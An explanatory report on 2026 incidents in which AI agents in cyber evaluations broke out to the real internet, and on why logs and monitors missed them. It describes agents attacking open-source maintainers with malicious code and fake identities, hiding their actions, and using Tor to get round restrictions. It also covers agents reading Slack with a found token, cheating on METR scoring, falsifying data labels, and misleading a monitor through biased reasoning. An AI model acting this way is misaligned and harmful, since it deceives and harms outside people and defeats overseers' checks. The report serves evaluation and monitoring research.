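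Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both had open internet access, no cyber classifiers and no rule about what to do online, but one overstepped in 21% of its runs and the other in 3%. Some of that gap probably comes from the models themselves, though the numbers are small, and material left by earlier agents or an uneven spread of faulty prompts could also have contributed.

### Did the agents think the people were real?

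When UK AISI disclosed the incident in August, it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. UK AISI said its analysis up to then gave a "mixed picture".

An agent might correctly identify GitHub as a real website and still mistake a particular project on it for part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake about the business it attacked, and there is some evidence that the Mythos 5 agent made one here. According to the material that Willison reproduces, the agent searched the internet for words related to the setting of the challenge and found an open-source project that it appears to have wrongly connected with the task.

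The same material includes a summary of the agent's reasoning about its fake endorsement. The agent planned to post it a few minutes after its own reply to the malware warning, so that it would look like independent feedback. This is strong evidence that the agent meant to deceive, but weaker evidence that it thought it was deceiving a real person, because an agent that believed the maintainers were scripted characters would still need to fool them to win.

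The agents at UK AISI had less reason to think the internet was fake than the Claude agents at Irregular. UK AISI had given its agents real internet access, while Irregular had told its agents in the prompt that they had no connection. But UK AISI's prompt presented the whole task as an exercise, and an agent could have assumed that anything related to it online was part of the exercise.

Reading more of the written reasoning may not settle the matter, because Mythos 5's statements at Irregular poorly reflected the evidence it had seen. Anthropic's method of replaying a run with altered evidence could help more. In September, Anthropic said it planned an alignment assessment of the UK AISI transcripts too, and METR was due to carry out an independent review. In October, UK AISI published its own study of why Mythos 5 pursued the attack, under a title that refers to "alignment failures". In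 August, it had put more weight on how its own design choices enabled the behaviour.

### Testing the same behaviour in a simulation

The July runs could not show what Mythos 5 would have done if the maintainer had accepted its code. Repeating the test on the live internet would have put more people at risk. For its pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI instead used a simulation that included internet targets but had no connection to the real internet. UK AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers.

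According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts and then proposed an attack on targets outside the evaluation. It chose a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and created false identities to get the code through review. The reviewer in the simulation was deceived and approved the code.

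GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack in the simulation, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). No one had asked the models to attack these targets. UK AISI wrote in its summary, published on 28 September, that Astra does this more often than previous OpenAI models.

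These percentages are not comparable to the July ones, because the July count included any unsanctioned action, while the simulation counted only completed supply-chain attacks. Telling a model about earlier failures also makes it more likely to look for another way in. The 29.2% rate comes from a test built around a known kind of failure, so it is weak evidence of how often Astra would attack someone during ordinary work.

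UK AISI could change the conditions and rerun the test because nobody outside could be hurt. To check one suspected cause of the July incident, the institute rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. Punto Informatico also reports attacks when the instructions indicated that there was no internet connection. Astra's outputs described the attacks as harmless or not prohibited. Clearer instructions would therefore probably have helped in July, but they might not have prevented every attack.

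In the simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

The model that asked for permission also attacked most often, so its requests did not indicate that it would hold back, even though an operator would want an agent that is unsure of its limits to ask. UK AISI's setup was also partly to blame, because a vague reply to a request for permission leaves the agent to decide what is authorised, much as the missing internet rule had done in July. A test that clearly refused some requests would better show whether Astra accepts being told no.

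A sealed range with nothing beyond it would have revealed much less. If an agent had tried to reach GitHub, the evaluator would have seen at most a failed connection and would not have known whether the agent meant to download a tool or deceive a maintainer. With simulated websites and reviewers, the agent can carry out its plan, and the evaluator can see how far it goes and whether it stops when challenged.

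The institute considers simulation awareness, a form of evaluation awareness, the main limitation of these results. From the transcripts and earlier incidents, UK AISI concluded only that it was "possible" the model could attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. The simulation's designers also knew what to look for because they had seen the behaviour in July. A simulation contains only the places and people its builders thought to include, and the institute describes how to find new kinds of failure as an open technical question.

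OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. In realistic browsing and professional computer environments, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. The security firm Socket objects in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the model's system card included them. Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may have become more careful in office work and also more willing to overstep in a hacking task with its classifiers off. An average across settings would hide the difference.

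In December 2026, UK AISI published results from tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route in. The models had no internet access. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. But the network boundary again differed from what the institute had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a router misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's external machines. This time the unintended access led only to other parts of the simulation. The misconfiguration made the test easier than planned, and UK AISI intends to correct it in future versions.

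## Why logs and monitoring missed the activity

An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer leaves evidence. Suppose the agent in the haulage company example gives up on the company's database and logs in to a real firm's website instead. The transcript will contain its command, the website's reply and perhaps a sentence of reasoning about whether the site is real. If the evaluator logs network traffic, the log will also contain an entry for a connection to a public address, with the time and the amount of data sent. Security software may match that entry to a suspicious pattern and send somebody an alert.

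An alert during the run gives someone a chance to stop the attack, while someone who reads the transcript a month later can only warn the victim and limit the damage. In the 2026 cases, staff at the evaluator or the developer took between a few days and about seven months to notice the evidence.

### Who held the records

An evaluator can reach an unreleased model through the developer's API, which lets the evaluator's programs send text to the model and receive its replies. In this setup, the model runs on the developer's computers and the simulated network runs on the evaluator's. Either side can keep a transcript, but the evaluator can see traffic between its test machines and the rest of the internet much more easily than the developer can.

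The published accounts leave large gaps about what each organisation actually kept:

| Organisation | Records it is known to have held | What it has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Transcripts of its runs, including the models' reasoning | Whether it could see network logs from Irregular's machines |
| Irregular | Logs that it reviewed after the discovery | Whether these were transcripts, network logs or both, and how much of them its staff had read before |
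| OpenAI | None mentioned in its account | Whether it kept its own transcripts of the runs |
| Meta | An activity log with more than 10,000 entries | Whether it had the log before Irregular reported the problem |
| Google | None mentioned in press accounts | What it recorded, and whether anyone had read it |
| UK AISI | Transcripts of all 122 runs, and alerts from its own security monitoring | How much of the network traffic it recorded |

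In July, Anthropic wrote that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. This suggests that network logs existed, but Anthropic did not say who had them or how complete they were. Irregular says it is now "significantly expanding the manual review" of what models do in its tests, which implies that its staff were already reviewing some of this material.

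OpenAI learned of both its cases from the evaluators, and didn't hear about the UK AISI case until 3 August. OpenAI based its account on the two evaluators' findings and mentioned no logs of its own. It gave no sign that anyone there had noticed the attacks in any transcripts of these runs. If it had no transcripts, it depended entirely on the evaluators to notice the attacks.

Transcripts from unreleased models are also sensitive, so an evaluator can't easily bring in many temporary readers to help review them. METR (2026) sorts the information it handles into four levels. It puts outputs from private models, and any outputs that include a model's hidden reasoning, in the third level, just below business secrets such as a model's architecture or release date.

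### How the attacks came to light

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, prompted by the disclosure, Anthropic began to search its past cyber evaluations for agents that had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. On 24 July it identified three incidents involving six runs. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

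The earliest of these attacks happened in April. Anthropic tried to contact the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not detected the intrusions either.

One outside system, PyPI, did react by removing Mythos 5's malicious package. But nothing in Anthropic's account indicates that PyPI traced the package to an AI test, and Anthropic later told the PyPI team what had happened.

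The January incident took even longer to find. Anthropic's July review relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and they missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

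Finding all four known cases is fairly reassuring, but four is a small test. A method that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it began the search.

UK AISI detected the activity much sooner, three days after its test began. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that the agent had submitted malicious code to an open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

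UK AISI responded quickly and says that it identified the behaviour through its own procedures, but the alert owed a good deal to luck. The agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Without those restrictions, it might have kept using ordinary connections and triggered no alert. The public warning about the agent's malware didn't alert the institute, because the agent was using an invented identity and the warning went to GitHub's users.

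Neither discovery came from monitoring set up for the evaluation, and UK AISI had none for this test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Its wider effort to monitor its own agents had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

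UK AISI staff did read transcripts. They review them by hand for all the capability results UK AISI publishes, to check that cheating has not inflated the scores. This review helps keep results accurate, but it isn't designed to stop an agent while it works. It also may not catch an agent that deceives a stranger but still fails to find the flag, because that deception doesn't inflate any score.

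### Six runs in 141,006

Irregular says the attacks were very hard to find. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. The logs around them were full of attacks that the agents had permission to carry out. Irregular says existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag most of these permitted attacks too, and the logs are far too large for people to check by hand.

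By Anthropic's figures, 6 of 141,006 runs were affected, or about 1 in 23,500. When affected runs are this rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. A monitor might catch 99% of affected runs and wrongly flag only 1% of the others. It would then catch about six affected runs but also flag about 1,400 harmless ones, so only about 1 alarm in 240 would be real. If each alarm took half an hour to check, one person would need about 18 weeks of full-time work, whereas Irregular usually has two or three days to complete a set of tests.

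The monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall a long way, to about 1 in 23,500 harmless runs, for half of its alarms to be real.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a monitor that judges each action separately, because a run can contain 2,000 actions. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions would raise about 20 false alarms in a harmless run of that length. Assuming its mistakes are independent, it would flag almost every such run, and to wrongly flag only 1% of them, it could make only about one mistake per 200,000 actions.

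Reading a random sample doesn't help much either. A random 1% of Anthropic's transcripts, about 1,400, would have roughly a 6% chance of including any of the six affected runs (1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06). For a 95% chance of including at least one, reviewers would have to read about 39% of the transcripts, or 55,000. Even then, finding one run might not lead them to the others, because four of the six involved attacks on the same business but the other two were separate incidents. Anthropic has not said how large a sample it normally reviewed.

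These calculations support Irregular's account of the difficulty, but the two companies' rates measure different things. Anthropic divided the number of affected runs by the number of runs of its own models in which it believed internet access was possible. Irregular counted "advanced simulations", presumably across all its customers, and has not published the total. The figure of 1 in 23,500 is consistent with "fewer than 1 in 10,000" but does not confirm it. It also excludes the January run, whose transcript was among those the July review missed.

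Neither rate measures how likely an agent is to attack a real system once it is stuck and has an open connection, because both denominators probably include many runs in which the agent found the flag or gave up without looking any further. The rate within one scenario could be much higher. Anthropic has not said how many times it ran the Opus 4.7 scenario, but if it ran it 100 times, the four attacks would be 4% of the runs, and a person who read ten of the transcripts at random would have about a 35% chance of finding at least one. Reading a few transcripts from every scenario can therefore be a better use of time than reading the same number from all scenarios combined.

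Rarity also doesn't explain what happened at UK AISI, where agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. The hypothetical monitor described above would have raised about 11 alarms, ten of them real. Someone reading ten completed transcripts at random would have had about a 59% chance of finding an affected run. The institute itself points to its lack of purpose-built monitoring rather than rarity.

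### Why an outbound connection should have been enough

In a sealed environment, a monitor can detect a problem without telling permitted attacks from forbidden ones, although Irregular's explanation assumes it has to make that distinction. No test machine there should be able to contact the outside world, so any outbound connection means something has gone wrong, whatever the agent intended. A simple program can check each destination against a short list of permitted addresses and send an alert about any other. The list may need only one entry, the model's own API. Anthropic now asks its partners to allow no other outside connection by default.

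This avoids most of the base-rate problem, because the evaluator is looking for the open connection rather than the rare run in which an agent misuses it. Computers often contact the outside world by themselves, for example to fetch software updates or set their clocks, so there could still be false alarms. But in a network that should be sealed, even an alert about a successful software update is useful, because it exposes the opening before an agent finds it.

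In the Mythos 5 run, such an alert could have given somebody hours to stop the agent before it published the package that real machines installed. The agent reached the real internet at about action 30 of 1,881 and published the package at about action 1,400. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted at least 10 hours of active work, so if the agent worked at a steady pace, at least seven hours passed between those two actions.

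Irregular's point about attacks coming late in a run does not apply well to this case. It fits Opus 4.7 better, since that agent targeted a real business only after about 1,800 actions. But even there, the machine's direct internet access made an attack possible earlier.

The amount of data did not make detection impossible either. Anthropic's July review covered the same kind of transcripts, full of the same permitted attacks, and found all three incidents by the day after it began. This was possible because Anthropic checked whether agents had reached the internet, which is much easier to determine than whether a particular attack was acceptable. The review still missed the January incident, but earlier searches for internet access would probably have found at least some of the attacks sooner.

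Irregular has not said whether it had an alert for outbound connections or, if it did, why nobody acted on it. One possible reason the activity was missed is that Irregular gives agents controlled internet access in some scenarios. If sealed and open tests share the same systems, outbound traffic is normal on those systems, so the monitoring software needs a record of which tests should be sealed, and that record may not have existed. Anthropic attributed the open connection partly to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, and Irregular says it plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and agreeing on it with customers.

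A developer that cannot see the evaluator's network has to look for outbound connections in the transcripts, which are less reliable than network logs for this purpose. In Anthropic's wider search, the first pass flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, and the great majority of those flagged contained nothing like the four incidents. A web address can appear in a transcript just because the agent read it in a document, whereas a network log contains only connections that machines made or attempted.

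### When internet access is allowed

Once an evaluator allows internet access, an outbound connection is no longer a sign that something is wrong. Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary network log shows where the traffic went and how much data moved, but not what it contained. To judge whether a connection is acceptable, a monitor also needs the transcript and a rule on internet use, which UK AISI had left out.

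Some traffic is still suspicious. Tor is one example, since an agent shouldn't need to hide its location to download a scanning program. Another is traffic to tunnelling services, which can make a private machine reachable from the public internet. GPT-5.6 Sol used one to expose its server, and UK AISI has not said whether this triggered an alert. Such alerts depend on somebody having thought of the pattern beforehand, and they won't catch an agent that sends a deceptive message through a popular website.

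Switching off the release safeguards removes another possible source of warnings. In Anthropic's incidents, it also turned off the usual misuse monitoring. Anthropic's later tests suggest that leaving a cyber classifier on in a silent mode, so that it reports dangerous requests without blocking them, would not have worked. Anthropic ran three of its cyber classifiers on the transcripts of its first three incidents. All of them triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When run on the agents' actions alone, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the agent reached the public internet.

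Such a classifier would have stopped both the attacks and the test. If it had only sent alerts without blocking anything, it would have flagged nearly every run, as Irregular says existing tools do. Evaluators need a monitor that accounts for the rules of the exercise.

### How reliable are AI monitors?

After its July incident, UK AISI reviewed about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The transcripts contained close to four million messages. At ten seconds per message, one person would need more than five years of full-time work to read them, so software, usually another AI model, has to do most of the checking.

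There is still little evidence on how often these AI reviewers make mistakes. UK AISI was working on the question before the incident, and its *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) gives preliminary results from transcript analysis. The most relevant figures for the 2026 cases come from Anthropic, which tested several of its monitors on its first three incidents. One, the classifier behind "auto mode" in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, checks each action before it happens. Another, an offline monitor, reads transcripts afterward and is meant mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage.

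| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions | About 50% of actions during the attack | Would have flagged the incident (no percentage given) |
| Offline monitor without the agent's reasoning | About 50% of actions | Not reported | Not reported |

The offline monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run because it relied on the agent's biased account, which described everything around the agent as simulated. When researchers removed the agent's reasoning and left only the instructions, the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

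By contrast, the offline monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if the model had not identified the harm in its reasoning. The commands and results did not trigger the monitor, perhaps because they don't clearly show on their own that anyone was harmed.

Hiding a model's reasoning from a monitor can therefore improve detection in one case and worsen it in another. An evaluator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate any alarm from either run. This would probably have caught both attacks, though it would also produce more false alarms. An evaluator whose agreement gives it no access to the reasoning can only run the monitor without it. Such an evaluator might have done better than Anthropic's monitor with Mythos 5 but would probably have missed the internal research model's attack.

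The auto-mode classifier's 7% shows a different weakness. Anthropic suspects that the internal model's run looked too much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and the classifier had instructions not to block the intended parts of such exercises. Irregular sensibly wants monitors to consider a test's context, but a monitor told to ignore normal attacks may also ignore an attack on somebody outside the test. The instructions would have to specify which machines are in scope as well as saying that hacking is allowed.

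Anthropic also reports that its newer live monitors, which it built to detect escapes from test environments, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it gives no percentage. More importantly, it doesn't report how often any of the monitors would wrongly flag a harmless hacking run, although it says it keeps the cyber and auto-mode classifiers out of cyber evaluations because they flag so much. A monitor that flags half of the actions in an attack is useful only if it flags far fewer in a normal exercise. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can repeat the calculation for 141,006 runs with real figures.

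One per cent of the Mythos 5 run would be about 19 actions, yet Anthropic says the monitor would likely have missed the incident. Presumably, harmless runs also produce a few scattered flags, and reviewers could not follow up every one.

These were also relatively easy cases, since Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal what it did. In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, agents often tried to hide what they had done, according to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*. Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor even though Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of being dishonest. An agent trying to mislead a monitor might do so more effectively.

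Finally, a person has to take the alarm seriously. Anthropic had a related problem when automated monitors flagged some of its model training environments as flawed. Human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A reviewer checking 1,400 alarms with six real cases among them would be under much greater pressure to dismiss warnings.

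## What a test cannot show even when it runs as planned

Suppose the engineers in the haulage company example get everything right. No machine on their network can reach the internet, the prompt lists the systems the agent may attack, and reviewers read every transcript without missing anything. In 100 runs, the agent never goes beyond its instructions. This result doesn't show that the model will behave just as well for the developer's customers. The simplest reason is that 100 runs are too few to rule out rare failures.

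### Rare behaviour

If an agent oversteps with probability p in each run, and the runs don't influence one another, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

where (1 − p)^n is the chance that every run is clean. The table gives this chance for a test of 122 runs, the size of UK AISI's July exercise, and for one of 3,000.

| True rate | Chance of at least one event in 122 runs | Chance in 3,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
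|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 71% | Almost 100% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2% | 26% | About 30,000 |

Irregular put the rate of its incidents below 1 in 10,000. At 5,000 runs every 72 hours, 30,000 runs would take 18 days, and Irregular usually has to divide its runs among several models.

A clean result does rule out high rates. Zero events in 122 runs rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate above about 2.5%, because an evaluator would see no events at that rate only about 5% of the time. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs. The result is enough to distinguish a model from Mythos 5, which overstepped in 21% of its runs in July, but not to distinguish a rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in a million.

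As models improve, evaluators need more runs to find the misbehaviour that remains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which gave models a simulated research task about the welfare of AI systems. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

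Rare behaviour matters because a model does far more work after release than in any test. A model that did a hypothetical million tasks a day and overstepped in 1 of every 10,000 would overstep 100 times a day. But the rate from a hacking test can't simply be applied to ordinary work, because most customers don't ask a model to break into anything, and an agent drafting a letter has little reason to attack a stranger's server.

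OpenAI ran a test closer to ordinary work by replaying 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation, had the new model produce the last turn and used another model to simulate the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 tasks, or about 1 in 1,600, and by GPT-5.6 Sol in 73. At Astra's rate, a test of 122 such tasks would have had about a 7% chance of including even one that the monitor flagged. In one flagged task, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service, without asking. OpenAI treats these figures mainly as a signal about risk inside the company, since its customers use the model differently.

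The formula also assumes the same rate in every run, which is rarely true. In UK AISI's simulation of supply-chain attacks, Astra went after out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. UK AISI's figure of 29.2% for completed attacks must come from different runs or a different way of counting. An evaluator who did 122 runs, all with the stricter instructions, would have had about a 61% chance of seeing no out-of-scope attempts. An average across both versions would depend on how many runs used each.

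### What a score leaves out

More runs don't help if the score doesn't reflect the behaviour. In the haulage company example, an agent that stole the flag from the evaluation firm's scoring machine would get the same mark as one that broke into the database as intended.

Even when an agent breaks no rule, its score may also not show how it got the result. ExploitBench, one of the tests in Astra's system card, gives a model a known flaw in V8, a JavaScript engine, and measures how far it gets in turning that flaw into a working attack. In one task, Astra couldn't build an attack from the flaw it was given. Instead, it remembered a different flaw and used that to run its own code, which earns full marks. Astra scored 100% on the whole benchmark, and OpenAI thinks that memory of old vulnerabilities may have inflated the result.

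The way an evaluator counts cheating can change a result far more than this. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work.

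METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have completed the task without one, while counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

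METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR could reclassify only the cheating it detected. Any cheating it missed would count as honest success under all three methods, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

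An evaluator can score how a model pursues a goal separately from whether it achieves it. OpenAI did this after the attack on Hugging Face, using hard problems from ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. It planted a second flag in a vulnerable service near the real target, such as an internal Python package registry, and recorded whether the model attacked that service. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted services in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it found the intended flag in 1.3% of runs. A score based only on the intended flag would have shown that Astra nearly always failed, but not that it refrained from attacking the planted services.

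### What the test never tries

Astra's clean record on those planted services did not predict its behavior in UK AISI's simulation, where it went after out-of-scope targets in 12% of samples under the less explicit instructions. Both were hacking tests without the usual cyber safeguards, but the forbidden target was a nearby service in OpenAI's test and an open-source project on the simulated internet in UK AISI's. UK AISI also had Astra help with AI safety research at a simulated company and found no unprompted sabotage. A developer that commissioned only one of these three tests would have had a very different impression of the model depending on which one it chose.

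OpenAI notes that its result of zero comes from two planted services in unusually difficult tasks and provides limited evidence about anything else. UK AISI warns that its tests cover a narrow range of undesired behaviour.

Time also limits what an evaluator can try. Apollo tested Astra for three days in six environments, and for two of those days it had high-volume access to a version with visible reasoning. UK AISI's harder capture-the-flag tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, averaged five runs of up to 50 million tokens. Five runs may be enough to estimate a success rate across many tasks. But if an agent oversteps in 10% of its runs on one task, there is only about a 41% chance that five runs will include a case.

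With a fixed amount of computing power, the evaluator has to choose between many short runs and a few long ones, and short runs can miss behaviour that appears late. At Irregular, Opus 4.7 turned to a real business only after about 1,800 actions, so a run stopped earlier would have left a clean transcript. When a model's performance is still improving at the largest budget tested, OpenAI's playbook recommends reporting the score as a lower bound on its capability. The same caution makes sense for harmful behaviour, since an agent that hasn't overstepped when its tokens run out might have done so with more.

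Most of these tests also examine one agent at a time. At UK AISI in July, agents picked up accounts that earlier agents had left behind, and no test of an isolated agent would have shown that. OpenAI has since built a test in which an agent doing a browsing task can reach a simulated message board that contains instructions to behave improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and did not follow the instructions. But none of OpenAI's measurements cover communication between agents working for the same user within Codex, although OpenAI had noticed this in internal testing.

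Finally, the system that outside evaluators test may differ from the one customers use. Further training or new instructions can change a model's behaviour after the evaluator has finished. Apollo had a near-final version of Astra that OpenAI describes as representative. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without guardrails.

OpenAI measured the effect of instructions in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. With no special instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused some unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI added a policy on when to ask for approval, the figure fell to 8.0%. The policy lowered Astra's rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. An evaluator who tested Sol only with the policy would therefore have understated the risk to a business that removes it.

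### When the model recognises the test

Even a broad test with many runs can mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI published early evidence of this in September 2025. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this recognition made covert actions less common. They couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model noticing the tests.

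A model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it, and may mention a test without changing its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for distinguishing between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Most measurements from 2026 cover only one or two of the three.

Models' ability to recognise tests is fairly well established. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a real need or to measure performance. They then calculated how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared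 with 50% for guessing, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

The models that gave these scores had been asked to look for a test. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly. They did not measure whether recognising a test affects behaviour. The result also depends on which real transcripts were used. All the models tended to judge conversations with Claude as more realistic than those with GPT or Gemini, and which model had produced the real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings.

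A model's output is a poor guide to whether it has noticed that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. In each model's internal activity, they found a pattern that distinguished test prompts from real ones, though far from perfectly. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the strength of the internal pattern barely predicted which responses would mention a test.

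One explanation is that the models detected the tests but didn't mention them. Another is that the pattern reflected something simpler than awareness, since benchmark questions differ from users' messages in style and subject. But Heidari and colleagues found that artificially strengthening the pattern made some models mention tests more often, so it has some connection with what the models write. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that a model took the situation to be real just because the transcript doesn't mention a test.

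Such mentions are common in some pre-release tests. At one high reasoning setting, Apollo found them in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of the older GPT-5.5's. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Given these rates and the short testing window, Apollo believes that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Heidari and colleagues also cite an Anthropic system card that describes an outside evaluator declining to issue an alignment assessment for a similar reason.

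Models are less likely to mention being tested when the test is more realistic. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which was done by a mix of models, so either the models or the software that looked for these remarks sometimes mistook real work for a test. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that stated awareness explains Astra's better record, but it doesn't rule out awareness that Astra didn't state.

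It is much less certain whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more than earlier Anthropic models did, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which stated awareness had little effect on what reasoning models did.

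Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 gave a similar result. Apollo gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose by leading it to understand that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly. Its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none in versions without the threat. Recognition did not lead to deliberate failure, but a model that suspected a test of its honesty would also have had reason to answer correctly.

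Anthropic got more direct evidence by weakening the internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, while other results changed little. The ordinary test may therefore have made the model look slightly safer than it is. However, wondering whether a request is a test may also help the model recognise misuse. If it does this with real users too, the ordinary test was accurate, and the intervention removed a protection the model normally has.

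Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. An agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated may see no harm in attacking them. UK AISI found that Astra often considered whether the supply-chain simulation was real, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the simulation is much weaker evidence of danger after release. But a model can be wrong about this, as the Claude agents at Irregular were when they mistook the real internet for a replica. An agent that intends to attack only simulated targets is still dangerous if it can't reliably tell which targets are simulated.

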